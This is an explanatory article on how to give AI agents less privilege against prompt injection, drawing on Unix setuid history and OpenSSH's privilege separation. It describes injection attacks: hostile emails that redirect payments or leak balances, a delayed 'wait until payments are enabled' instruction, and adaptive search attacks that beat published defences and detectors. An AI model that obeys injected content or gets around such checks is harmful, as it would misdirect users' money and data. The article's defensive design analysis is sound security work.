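# Temporary and permanent privilege reduction for AI agents, with lessons from privilege separation

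## What it means to give up privilege for a while or for good

Privilege reduction means taking away part of what a program can do, so that an attacker who takes control of it gains less. A privilege, or authority, is anything a program can do because the system around it allows it, such as writing a file or sending a payment. A program can regain a privilege it has dropped temporarily, but not one it has dropped permanently. Operating systems have long offered both kinds of reduction, and people who build AI agents now have to choose between them.

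An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to read mail, run a command or make a payment. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state over many turns and carries out multi-step plans. The model only produces text. Ordinary software finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and adds the results to the context, which is the text the model reads when choosing its next action. A session is a stretch of work with one continuous context, and a new session starts without the earlier text. Many designs also include a monitor, which is trusted code outside the model that allows or denies each call. An agent loses a privilege only when the monitor refuses the call or the software stops offering the tool. Instructing the model not to make payments does not remove the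 privilege, because a payment call would still go through.

### Prompt injection

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox, fetch web pages and pay bills, and the user asks it to pay the bill in a supplier's latest email. The assistant calls the mail tool, which adds the text of the email to the model's context. The model finds the amount and the account number in the email and calls the payment tool. The user's request and the supplier's email are both text in the same context, and a language model has no formal way to tell which parts are instructions and which are data.

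An attacker who can write into that email can therefore use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. The model may follow them as if the user had given them. The hidden text might ask for an extra action, such as fetching a web address with the user's bank balance added to the end, which sends the balance to whoever runs the site. Or it might request no extra action and just state that the supplier has changed banks, so that the assistant makes the payment the user asked for, but to the wrong account. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, one email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that summarises it.

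Researchers measure the danger with simulated worlds, and the benchmark they cite most in this field is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four worlds: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 tasks that a user might set and 27 goals that an attacker might have, then paired every task with every goal in the same world, which gave 629 security cases. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals there is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Ordinary code checks the simulated bank to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The benchmark yields three figures: how many tasks the agent completes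 when nobody attacks, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved, which is the attack success rate. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Models have become much harder to hijack. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and in September it called Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Part of that robustness comes from the product rather than the model, because Anthropic ran its injection tests with the safeguard that passes some blocked requests to an older model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from OpenAI's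 own tests of the GPT-5.6 family. The Sol variant failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through mail, web pages or files, as in the bill example.

These rates come from a test environment and do not give the probability of a breach. Still, 3.77% is high when an attempt takes only one email. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eighteen tries. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better.

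Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how much attackers gain from such learning. They attacked twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (a user's own attempts to get forbidden output from a model), with methods tuned to each. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the twelve, but the tuned attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of them. In the search attack, a language model proposed variants of the injected text, and the attackers scored each variant against the defended system and used the scores to guide the next round.

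Two of the defences work through the prompt alone. One uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Stock attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the stock attacks to 96% with the search. Of four detectors that scan for injections, the most resistant still let 71% through. One text that got past a detector looked like a dull office notice saying that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter that blocks such notices will also block a good deal of real mail. On a selected subset of the cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in a red-teaming competition, taken together,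 succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, feedback that an outsider would rarely have, such as the detector's confidence score. The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed with an ordinary email, but it does undermine any near-zero figure based on a fixed list of old attacks. Dongol (2026) cites the result in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* to support the more general claim that no benchmark can show that no attack succeeds.

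All twelve defences try either to keep the model from giving in to a hostile prompt, whether an injection or a jailbreak, or to detect the attack. None of them takes a tool away from the agent, so their failure is not evidence against doing that. If anything, it is the main argument for it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model will stay vulnerable. It argues that, to be safe anyway, the system must make it impossible for untrusted input, once the agent has taken it in, to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This rule is awkward for the bill-paying assistant, because it has to read the email before it can know what to pay, and a payment is as consequential as any action it can take.

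### Least privilege, and for how long

The idea of limiting a program in advance is much older than language models. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out design principles that security engineers still teach. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage that a mistake or a break-in can do.

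The principle removes the web tool from the bill-paying agent at once, because paying a bill from an email does not require fetching web pages. The agent then cannot leak the bank balance through a web address, whatever the model believes. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an automatic version of this in 2024. Before the agent saw any untrusted data, the model had to choose the tools needed for the task, and the system withheld the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. Most of the gain came from cases where the user's task only required reading and the attacker needed to write or send something.

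The filter failed in 17% of the test cases because the tools that the task needed were also enough for the attack. For example, the bill-paying assistant can't do its job without the payment tool, and an attacker can use the same tool to get a payment. The filter also fails when nobody can list the tools in advance, for instance because the contents of one message determine what the agent has to do next.

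The privilege must still be limited in time, and the principle of least privilege gives little guidance on how to do this. It limits privileges to what "the job" requires, but a job can be a single call, a whole request, or a year of keeping someone's accounts. The assistant needs access to mail for a few seconds and then, at the end of the task, access to payments for perhaps a second. A designer who takes the shortest reading of "job" will turn payments on for only that second, which looks like the strictest form of least privilege.

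Giving up a privilege temporarily may not be enough. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an injection that tells the agent to wait. Suppose that on Monday the assistant summarises a newsletter with its payment tool switched off. The newsletter contains an instruction to send money to a certain account as soon as payments become possible. The assistant can't send the money that day. On Tuesday the user asks it, in the same session, to pay a bill, and the system switches payments on. Monday's newsletter is still in the context. The system removed the privilege at the right time but restored it while the model was still tainted, that is, possibly under the influence of untrusted content. A fresh session on Tuesday would have cleared the newsletter from the context, unless the assistant had saved something from it in long-term memory.

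AgentDojo as published in 2024 could not measure this attack, because it did not cover agents that receive several tasks over time without a context reset. Chu groups attacks by whether they occur within one model call, within one session or across several sessions, and found no benchmark that tests the last group among those surveyed up to April 2026. A low attack success rate on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to return a privilege once a task is over.

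### Who can bring a privilege back

Systems that drop privileges differ most in who can reverse the drop. There are three arrangements, and the bill-paying assistant could run under any of them.

In one kind of temporary reduction, the restricted party can restore its own privilege. For example, an AI assistant might give up access to payments while it reads mail, then call a function to get that access back. Unix has supported this for decades for certain programs through a saved user ID, which lets a program return to an identity it has set aside. This protects against mistakes, because a stray payment call fails while the assistant is reading mail. It does very little against a hijacked model, because the injected text can include an instruction to call the function first.

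In another arrangement, the model can request the privilege, but only an outside party can restore it. The user might press a button, or a monitor might check that the payee is on a list of known suppliers. How much protection this gives depends on the information the outside party uses to decide. A user who approves "Pay £1,240 to Harlow Paper?" without seeing the account number, or without comparing it with an old invoice, approves a payment to whatever account number the email contained. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

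Under the strictest arrangement, nobody can restore the privilege to the restricted party, and only a new process or session can hold it. Once the assistant has read the email, that session can never make a payment, even with approval from the user or the monitor. One way to enforce this for agents is a fence, a rule that removes chosen tools no later than a session's first untrusted read. This works only if nothing grants the tools back. The waiting newsletter is then harmless for the rest of the session, but the session also cannot finish the task. Another session has to make the payment, and it needs to get the amount and the payee from somewhere.

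The first two arrangements are temporary drops and the last is permanent, but temporary drops differ greatly depending on whether the agent can restore its own privilege or must wait for someone else to restore it. Four questions help distinguish such arrangements: what authority the system removes, what event restores it, who controls that event, and what data passes from the restricted period into the privileged one.

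Giving up a privilege often removes less power than it seems to. An assistant that has lost its payment tool but kept its web tool can no longer lose the user's money directly, though it can still leak the contents of the inbox. A monitor can also remove part of a tool's power, for instance by allowing payments only to accounts that the user has paid before.

Which event restores a privilege and who controls that event are separate questions, because the party that seems to control the event may not be the one that can cause it. For example, a rule may restore a model's permission to make payments "when the reading is finished." If the system relies on the model's report to know that the reading is finished, then the model controls the event, and so does anyone who can inject text into the model's context, even though the rule seems to leave the decision to the system.

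After a permanent privilege drop, any work that needs the privilege must happen in a new session, so the designer has to decide what the old session can pass to it. If the session that read an email passes a written summary to the session that makes the payment, the summary may carry an injection from the email. If it passes only an amount and an account number, and plain code checks that each is a number in the right format, no instruction can get through. A false account number can still pass that check, so the paying session needs to compare it with something the email could not have influenced, such as the account number on file from the supplier's earlier bills.

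## Setuid programs and the saved user ID in Unix

Unix programmers have long had to choose between dropping privileges temporarily and dropping them permanently, because Unix lets ordinary users run certain programs with another user's privileges. Each user has a numeric user ID. Each file has its owner's ID and permission bits, which determine separately whether the owner and other users may read, write or execute the file. User 0, known as root, is the administrator and can access everything.

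Permission bits are too coarse for some legitimate purposes. *Protection of Data File Contents* (Ritchie 1979), a patent that Bell Laboratories applied for in 1973, gives the example of a file that lists how much computer time each user has consumed. Users should be able to read only their own record, but the bits cannot express that. Ritchie added one more bit, which matters only for program files. If it is on, the system treats anyone who runs the program as its owner until the program ends. The owner of the accounting file can then write a small program that checks who started it and prints only that person's record.

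This became known as the setuid bit, and programs that have it are called setuid programs. For example, passwd, the command for changing one's password, runs as root because only root can write to the password file. In *How To Write a Setuid Program* (1987), Bishop describes such programs as a way to acquire new privileges for a limited time. But the privileges last for the whole run, so an attacker who exploits a bug anywhere in a root-owned setuid program can do anything root can. Programmers therefore wanted to hold the privileges for only part of the run.

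### Adding a temporary drop

Early Unix gave each process, or running program, two user IDs. The real user ID is that of the person who started the process, and the system checks the effective user ID when the process opens a file. A process could change them with one system call, setuid(), which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In an ordinary user's process, the call could only copy the real ID over the effective one, while in a root process it overwrote both. Either way, the process kept no copy of the privileged ID, so every drop from root was permanent.

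Torek explains why that was a problem in *Re: UIDs* (1995), a newsgroup post that recounts this history from memory. A program running as root opens every file as root, including files that its user has no right to see. Unix had a call that checked whether the real user was allowed to open a given file, but somebody could replace the file after the check and before the program opened it. Bishop describes a workaround for programs that need to create a file in the user's name. The program splits into two processes. The child permanently gives up its privilege and creates the file, while the parent stays privileged and sends the child the data through a pipe. OpenSSH's much later two-process design divides the work in a similar way.

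BSD, the Berkeley version of Unix, solved the problem in its 4.2 release by letting a process swap its real and effective user IDs. A root-owned program run by user 1000 could start with real ID 1000 and effective ID 0, swap them to open the file with the user's rights, and then swap back. Torek notes that it was easy to swap an odd number of times by accident and continue under the wrong identity.

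System V, the AT&T version, added a third ID to each process, the saved user ID, which keeps the privileged ID while the effective ID is something else. Torek considered the idea good but the implementation terrible. The new temporary drop had the same name as the old call, setuid(), and which drop a process got depended on whether it ran as root. Root processes got the permanent drop, although they had the most use for a temporary one. All other processes got the temporary drop and could not make a permanent one. Casper Dik of Sun Microsystems replied to Torek that the fourth release of System V had given root processes a temporary drop but still offered other processes no permanent one. BSD adopted the saved ID in its 4.4 release and made both kinds of drop available to every process.

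### The three IDs in a worked example

Modern Unix systems keep a real, an effective and a saved user ID for each process. When a user starts a setuid program, the kernel sets the effective and saved IDs to the program owner's ID and leaves the real ID unchanged. A process whose effective ID is 0 (root) can set its IDs to any value. Any other process can, roughly, only copy values that its three IDs already hold. A process that has given up root can therefore return to it only if one of the three is still 0.

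When user 1000 runs a setuid program that root owns, the program can change its user IDs with seteuid(), which changes only the effective ID, or with setresuid(), whose arguments set the real, effective and saved IDs in that order.

| Step | Call | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program starts | none | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary drop | seteuid(1000) | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| Injected code after the temporary drop | seteuid(0) succeeds | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
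| Permanent drop from the start | setresuid(1000, 1000, 1000) | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Injected code after the permanent drop | seteuid(0) fails | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

An attacker can inject machine instructions into a running process, for instance by sending more data than a memory buffer can hold. The kernel cannot distinguish a system call made by this injected code from one made by the program itself. After a temporary drop, the attacker can therefore restore the process's root privileges with one call.

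Torek points out that a permanent drop lasts only until the process starts another setuid program. The injected code could run the same root-owned program again, and the new run would begin with real, effective and saved user IDs of 1000, 0 and 0. That doesn't give the attacker root, because the kernel loads the program afresh from its file, without the injected code. The attacker would have to take over the new run too, before it drops its privilege.

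The new run still inherits some things from the unprivileged user, and Bishop shows how they can undo the benefit of starting afresh. One is PATH, a setting that lists the directories where the system looks for commands. If a setuid program runs a command called printfile without giving its full location, a user can write a hostile program of that name, put its directory at the front of PATH and start the setuid program. The hostile printfile then runs as root, even though the user changed only a setting and injected no code into the setuid program.

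### What the calls really do

By 2002 the main Unix systems had several calls for changing a process's user IDs, and these behaved differently from one system to another. Chen, Wagner and Dean, in *Setuid Demystified* (2002), blame much of the confusion on POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. Under POSIX, setuid() changes all the IDs if the process has "appropriate privileges" and otherwise only the effective one, but POSIX lets each system define that term differently.

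Chen and colleagues first read the kernel source code but found this too slow and error-prone. They then used a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the transitions between them. Each state is one combination of real, effective and saved IDs, and each transition is a system call. With 32-bit user IDs there are 2^96 combinations, too many to list. However, the kernel treats all ordinary users alike, so a process with the IDs 100, 100 and 100 has the same options as one with 200, 200 and 200. For a program that switches between root and a single ordinary user, each of the three IDs is either zero or nonzero, which leaves eight states.

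Chen and colleagues found the transitions by running them on the real kernel. For every state and every call, their software created a new process, put it in that state, made the call and recorded the resulting IDs. Building the model this way took a few seconds and revealed several mistakes in the one they had made by hand. The method works only if the result of a call depends on nothing outside the recorded state, which they had to check by reading the source. On Linux the result also depended on a separate permission flag, so they added it to the state.

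The automata for setuid() were the same on Linux 2.4.18 and Solaris 8 but different on FreeBSD 4.4. After its temporary drop, the program in the table has real and effective IDs of 1000 and a saved ID of 0. When it finishes its privileged work, it calls setuid(1000) to make the drop permanent. On FreeBSD the call sets all three IDs to 1000. On Linux and Solaris it sets only the effective ID, because that ID is no longer 0, and the saved ID stays at 0. The call reports success on all three systems, so a programmer who tests on FreeBSD can ship code to Linux that drops privileges only temporarily.

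The model also revealed a bug in the Linux kernel. Linux processes have a fourth ID, the fsuid, which governs access to files and normally follows the effective ID. The kernel developers intended that the fsuid could be 0 only if at least one of the other three was, so that a program written without knowledge of the fsuid could still drop root completely. Chen and colleagues found a sequence of three calls that broke this rule:

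1. A process with all its IDs at 0 sets its real and effective IDs to an ordinary user and leaves the saved ID at 0.
2. It explicitly sets the fsuid back to 0, which the saved 0 permits.
3. It sets the saved ID to the ordinary user as well. The effective ID does not change during this call, so the kernel neglects to update the fsuid.

The process ends up with three ordinary IDs and root's access to files. The Linux developers confirmed the bug.

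### Two drops that sendmail did not complete

The mail server sendmail is an example of the harm such details can cause. Ordinary users can start it to submit mail, and it needs extra privilege to write to the mail queue. It also lets users supply their own configuration files. Since such a file may be hostile, sendmail was supposed to give up its extra privilege permanently before reading it.

Sendmail 8.10.1 ran as a root-owned setuid program and dropped root by calling setuid() with the user's real ID. If the real, effective and saved IDs were 1000, 0 and 0, the call should have set all three to 1000. On Linux, however, the permission flag decides whether a process has appropriate privileges, and a kernel bug allowed a user to start sendmail with the flag off. The call then changed only the effective ID and left the saved ID at 0, so an attacker who took over sendmail could regain root.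 In an advisory, Sendmail (2000) blamed the kernel, not sendmail, and warned that checking the call's return value would not help, because the call succeeded either way. Chen and colleagues blamed the design of setuid(), which does two different jobs depending on whether the process has appropriate privileges.

The next failure came from an attempt to make sendmail safer. From version 8.12.0, sendmail no longer ran as root but with a group, smmsp, that could read and write the mail queue. Processes have real, effective and saved group IDs as well as user IDs, and the group IDs give access to files that a group of users shares. To drop the smmsp group, sendmail called setgid(), the counterpart of setuid(). That call changes all three group IDs only if the effective *user* ID is 0. Because sendmail was no longer root, its saved group ID remained smmsp.

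Zalewski (2001), in *Multiple Local Sendmail Vulnerabilities*, reported the flaw together with several memory errors in the code that reads configuration files. Nobody had written that code to withstand attack, because it was supposed to handle hostile files only after Sendmail had dropped its privileges. Zalewski demonstrated crashes rather than a complete takeover, but an attacker who gained control through one of these errors could regain the group's privileges with one call and then read or alter other people's queued mail.

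### Checking that a drop worked

Both fixes test whether the privilege drop worked. After dropping root, sendmail 8.10.2 tries to become root again and will not run if the attempt succeeds. Version 8.12.1 does the same test for its group privileges.

Chen and colleagues recommend this test as the last of several precautions. Programs should avoid setuid() and use setresuid() wherever it exists, because setresuid() sets each ID explicitly and changes either all of them or none. They should drop group privileges before user privileges, since a process that has already given up root may be unable to clear its saved group. They should then read all the IDs back, and then check that an attempt to regain the privilege fails.

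Few programmers will remember all this, so Chen and colleagues wrote three wrapper functions that drop privilege temporarily, drop it permanently and restore it. To test the functions, they replaced all fifteen ID-changing calls in OpenSSH, the widely used remote login software. Those calls served eight tasks: four permanent drops, two temporary drops and two restorations. The functions covered all eight, though they did not handle groups.

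In *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (2008), Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner point out that Wagner's earlier work had left out supplementary groups, the additional groups a user belongs to. A setuid program inherits this list from the person who runs it, and only root can change it. If the program switches to another ordinary user's ID without changing the list, it keeps the groups of the person who ran it, which may give it access that its author never planned.

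Tsafrir and colleagues also looked for a new example of a failed drop and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. Its function for permanently changing identity relied on setuid() to update all three IDs, but on Linux, Solaris and AIX, setuid() does this only if the process is root. An attacker who took over Exim could have regained its special privileges and read all the mail on the system. The bug was in the latest release at the time, six years after *Setuid Demystified* described the same mistake.

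Their procedure sets the supplementary groups, then the group IDs, then the user IDs, and finally compares them all with the intended identity. If anything differs, they advise stopping the program. In their tests, the comparison kept failing on FreeBSD. They traced this to the kernel, which stored the effective group as the first entry of the supplementary list, so that changing one changed the other, against the POSIX rules. On AIX, the procedure can't permanently drop the privileges of a process that isn't root, because such a process can change only its effective ID. The procedure is also unsafe in multithreaded programs, because a thread may run while the change of identity is half finished.

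*The UNIX Process Identity Crisis* (Dittmer, 2014) challenges some assertions in the earlier work and re-examines whether the POSIX standard is broken and whether the systems that claim to follow it do so. The practical advice for setuid programmers is much the same either way, because checking the outcome of a privilege change catches problems caused by either the standard or its implementation.

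OpenSSH now makes this check routinely. OpenBSD, the project that maintains OpenSSH, credits the practice to *Setuid Demystified* in a slide titled *Differences with security implications*. The code is in Ylonen's *uidswap.c* (1995), which the maintainers have revised many times since. Its function for permanent drops sets the group IDs and then the user IDs. It then tries to restore the old group and the old user, with two different calls for each, and aborts the program if any attempt succeeds. The function also won't run while a temporary drop is in force, which rules out the sequence that leaves a 0 behind on Linux.

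The test shows only that particular calls fail, and a process may pass it while still holding other authority. Bishop describes a setuid program that opens a sensitive file and then starts another program without closing it. The new program can read the file even if all its IDs are those of an ordinary user, because the kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, not at each read. FreeBSD's Capsicum later deliberately used open files as a form of permission, but in an old setuid program a file left open is usually an oversight.

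### The case for dropping privilege temporarily

Injected code can easily reverse a temporary drop, so a programmer might prefer to have the program give up all its privileges permanently at the start. Some programs can nearly do that. The ping command, which tests whether another computer responds, needs root only to open a special network connection, and it can do so before it handles any outside data.

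Other programs need their privilege at the end. The passwd command has to read the old and new passwords from the user before it can write to the password file. Tsafrir and colleagues give the example of a Mahjongg game with a shared high-score file. Players must not be able to edit the file themselves, so the game takes on the identity of the file's owner to record a score when the game ends. If it had permanently dropped that identity at the start, it could not record the score.

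During the long unprivileged stretch, a temporary drop protects against the program's own mistakes, because a bug that deletes the wrong file does far less harm under the player's identity than under root's. It also protects against some attacks. If a setuid program asks its user which file to print, and the user names a file that only root may read, the kernel refuses to open it as long as the program has set its effective ID to 1000. The attacker controls only the file name, not the instructions that the program executes, and so cannot make the program call seteuid(0). An AI agent lacks this separation between data and instructions, so a hostile email is closer to injected code than to a hostile file name.

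Tsafrir and colleagues turn least privilege into two rules for setuid programs. A program should keep its privileged periods few and short, and it should permanently give up the ability to regain a privilege as soon as it no longer needs it. Following the second rule requires knowing what the rest of the program will do. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) consider this reasoning tedious, so in *Transforming Code to Drop Dead Privileges* they use a compiler that analyses the whole program to help find the point after which a privilege is no longer needed. *PrivAnalyzer* (Criswell, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presents a companion tool that measures how much dropping privileges in this way reduces the risk from an attack. Both tools need the program's code in advance, so they could not determine when an AI agent has made its last payment and no longer needs the privilege to pay.

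### Removing the need for setuid programs

Torek ended the 1995 post by suggesting that the best solution would be to remove setuid programs altogether, but said this was not feasible in Unix. In *Practical Techniques to Obviate Setuid-to-Root Binaries* (2014), Jain, Tsai and colleagues showed that most of them could be eliminated on Linux. They studied the 28 most commonly installed programs that run as root through the setuid bit. About 89.5% of the more than 2.5 million Debian and Ubuntu systems in their survey had no other such programs.

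Most of these programs needed root because of eight system calls, which the kernel reserved for root even though some uses of them are safe for anybody. The mount command is typical. Users need it to attach a USB drive, but somebody who could attach any file system anywhere could replace the system's own programs. Linux therefore allows only root to make the mount system call, so the mount command runs as root and checks the user's request against a list that the administrator wrote. A bug in that checking code can give an attacker all of root's powers, including the power to change root's password.

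Jain and colleagues built Protego, a modified Linux whose kernel holds the list and checks every request against it. The mount command then runs with the user's own privileges, and an attacker who takes it over can attach only what the list allows. In effect, the kernel becomes the monitor, and it checks the particular device and location instead of checking whether the caller is root. Protego handles sudo, which lets users run commands as someone else, in a similar way.

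Protego handles the passwd command differently. On ordinary Linux, passwd runs as root because all users' entries are in shared files and the kernel can grant access only to a whole file. Protego splits these files into one per user and makes each user the owner of their own. passwd then has no root privilege to drop or restore, and someone who hijacks it while Alice is running it can damage only Alice's entry. A small background program copies changes into the old shared files for other software that reads them.

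These changes added or modified 715 lines of kernel code. Protego reduced the amount of code that runs with privilege by 12,717 lines, even after counting the trusted code it adds. Single operations slowed by at most 7.4% in tests, and compiling the Linux kernel took 1.4% longer. That left 91 less common setuid programs. Judging from their documentation, Jain and colleagues expected Protego's existing methods to suit 77 of them, perhaps with refinements, and thought the other 14 would need something else. An administrator can turn the setuid bit back on for a program that Protego does not support.

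Jain and colleagues also reviewed 618 known vulnerabilities in the programs they had studied. Forty had let attackers become root, and all forty were in code that runs without privilege under Protego. They established this by reading the reports and the code, not by repeating the attacks. They credit the small number that led to root mostly to the older practice of dropping privilege as soon as the last privileged call is done.

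## Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Protego can take root away from the mount command because the kernel can check each request against a fixed list. This does not work for a server that logs people in, because what the server may do depends on who has proved their identity, and the kernel does not track that. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes another approach, which its authors built into OpenSSH. It splits the server into two processes, one that keeps root and one that gives it up permanently and handles network communication.

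SSH is a protocol for logging in to another computer over an encrypted connection. OpenSSH's server program, sshd, accepts these logins and needs root at several points during a connection. At the start, it proves the server's identity with a private key that only root can read. It then checks the user's password against a database that ordinary users can't read, and starts a process under the user's identity. The user may later ask for a terminal, which only root can create. Sshd also needs the private key again when the client and server replace their encryption keys, which they do from time to time.

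Neither a temporary nor a permanent drop suits a single process with these needs. If sshd permanently dropped root before reading anything from the network, it could not check a password or take on the user's identity. If it dropped root after the login, it still could not renew keys or create terminals. After a temporary drop, injected code could restore root. The attacker may be anyone who can reach the server over the network, with or without an account. Before the split, sshd therefore kept root for the whole connection, and a bug in the code that decodes network packets could give a stranger control of the machine.

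### The monitor and its request table

With privilege separation, sshd starts a root process, called the monitor, for each new connection. The monitor creates a child process and a private channel to it. Before the child reads anything from the network, it limits its file system access to an empty directory and changes its user and group IDs to ones that nothing else uses. In a setup note from OpenSSH (2005), the directory is /var/empty and the account is sshd. The child then handles all communication with the client, including decoding, decompression and encryption. When it needs an operation that requires root, it sends the monitor a request.

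Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over the child completely and make any system call from it. The attacker still cannot read or write files. Nor can the attacker signal or debug the children of other connections, even though they run under the same user ID, because the kernel marks any process that has changed from root to another ID and lets only root do so. The child can still open network connections, which matters if other computers trust the server's address, and it can use up memory and processor time. The design also assumes that the kernel has no bug that the child could exploit.

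The attacker can also send requests to the monitor. The monitor accepts only those in a table, which changes as the login proceeds.

| Stage | What the child can request | What the monitor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Suitable numbers for the exchange, once | Access to the file that lists them |
| Key exchange | A signature that proves the server's identity, once | The server's private key |
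| User name | Whether a name is valid, once | The account database |
| Authentication | Whether a password is correct | The password database |
| Authentication | Whether a public key is acceptable, then whether a signature made with it is valid | The decision to log the user in |
| After login | A terminal, or a signature for new encryption keys | Root and the private key |

At first the child can make only the two key-exchange requests. Once the exchange is over, it can only request information about a user name, and after that it can make the authentication requests. If it makes a request that the table does not currently allow, the monitor shuts down.

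The child receives answers but not the secrets used to produce them. According to MIT's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, an attacker who controls the child could use a signature it receives to impersonate the server in one other connection, but not in later ones, because each requires a signature over new random values. The attacker could also guess passwords, but anyone can do that by connecting normally.

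The monitor must also not rely on the child for facts that affect the login. For example, some login methods send the user a random challenge that only the real user can answer. The monitor creates and remembers the challenge itself. If the child could choose it, an attacker who controlled the child could reuse an old challenge whose response they had recorded.

### Requests for information, files and a new identity

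Provos and colleagues divide the child's requests into three kinds by what the child gets back. Most are requests for information, such as whether a password is correct.

A request for a terminal works differently because the child needs to keep using the terminal. The monitor opens the terminal device and passes the child a file descriptor, which is the kernel's handle for an open file. The child can then use this terminal without the right to open any other. Provos and colleagues call this a capability request because the descriptor is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its use. Bishop warned that setuid programs sometimes passed on open files by accident, whereas OpenSSH deliberately passes only the one the child needs.

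A few old operating systems cannot pass descriptors between processes. Provos and colleagues noted in 2003 that privilege separation would have to end at login on such systems, so the process serving the logged-in user keeps root. According to the notes for release 10.6 (OpenSSH, 2026), a user could ask the server to forward network traffic, and the server would open reserved ports or connect to local services as root. The user did not have to inject any code, because the server carried out a normal request under the wrong identity. The developers disabled the options involved and plan to drop support for these systems.

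The third kind of request is a change of identity. After login, the process that talks to the client should have only the user's privileges. The child cannot make this change itself, because only root can switch to an arbitrary user.

### Changing identity by starting a new process

The monitor solves this by replacing the child:

1. The monitor decides that the login has succeeded.
2. The child packs up the state of the connection, sends it to the monitor and exits.
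3. The monitor creates a new process, which starts as root.
4. The new process permanently changes its user and group IDs to those of the logged-in user.
5. The new process unpacks the state and continues the connection.

The child process that handles the connection before login never regains any privilege. The monitor decides whether the login has succeeded, and if it has, a new process takes over the connection with the user's privileges. The monitor keeps root and continues to create terminals and sign key exchanges on request.

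The change should be invisible to the client, so the new process has to continue exactly where the old one stopped. To keep communicating with the client, it needs the encryption keys, the counters that number the packets in each direction, any data that has arrived but has not been processed, and the compression state.

This is the delicate step, because the state comes from a process that an attacker may have controlled. Provos and colleagues have the monitor pass most of the state on without unpacking it, so malformed data cannot trigger a bug there. The new process unpacks the data only after it has given up root, because otherwise it could process an attacker's data as root.

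The compression state was harder to transfer. OpenSSH compresses data with the zlib library, which replaces repeated text with references to earlier text, so its state depends on everything sent so far. The library keeps this state in many blocks of memory that refer to each other by address, so a copy at different addresses would not work. Provos and colleagues therefore wrote a memory manager that put the blocks in memory shared with the monitor. The new process could find them at their old addresses once the monitor had rebuilt some of the memory manager's records.

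This added a way to attack the monitor. In the notes for release 7.4, OpenSSH (2016) reported that some optimising compilers could remove safety checks from the memory manager. The child could reach the memory manager even when compression before login was switched off, as it had been by default for more than ten years. An attacker who had already taken over the child could potentially have used these flaws to attack the monitor. The developers removed compression before login, which left no compression state to transfer.

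An attacker can still send corrupted state to the new process and perhaps take it over. MIT considers this a small problem, because the new process runs as a user the attacker could log in as. The attacker can usually run any command as that user anyway. The exception is an account that OpenSSH restricts to certain commands, such as one that may only make backups.

Provos and colleagues considered a three-process design that would help with such accounts. The first child would stay alive after login to encrypt and decrypt the traffic, while another process ran the user's commands, so no state would have to move between them. They decided against it because it would improve security only slightly for ordinary accounts and would require more data copying and coordination.

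The argument for not worrying about corrupted state works in SSH because the person who can corrupt the state is also the person who logs in. It does not apply to summaries passed between an AI agent's sessions, because a stranger may have influenced them.

OpenSSH 10.4 made the server encode connection state more strictly and check it more thoroughly when passing it between processes (OpenSSH, 2026).

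### Measurements from 2003

Provos and colleagues counted how much code still ran as root after the split. Including the libraries, 8,391 lines ran with privilege and 17,589, about two thirds of the total, did not. Of OpenSSH's own code, three quarters ran without privilege. About two thirds of bugs would no longer let an attacker gain privileges if bugs were spread evenly through the code, but they are not. The count also does not show how easily an attacker can reach each line.

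Better evidence comes from five serious past flaws that Provos and colleagues examined. Three let attackers become root without logging in: an arithmetic error in the code that processes packets, a memory error in zlib and a bug in challenge-response login. The other two let logged-in users become root. All five were in code that runs without root privileges after the split. Some were discovered only after the design was in place, so it could not have been tailored to those. The zlib flaw also shows that separation can limit the damage from mistakes in other people's code, which an audit of OpenSSH alone would have missed.

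Splitting OpenSSH required changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000. In laptop tests without compression, a login took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, and a 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds with the split and 1.989 without it. These differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The overhead is small because bulk data never has to pass through the monitor.

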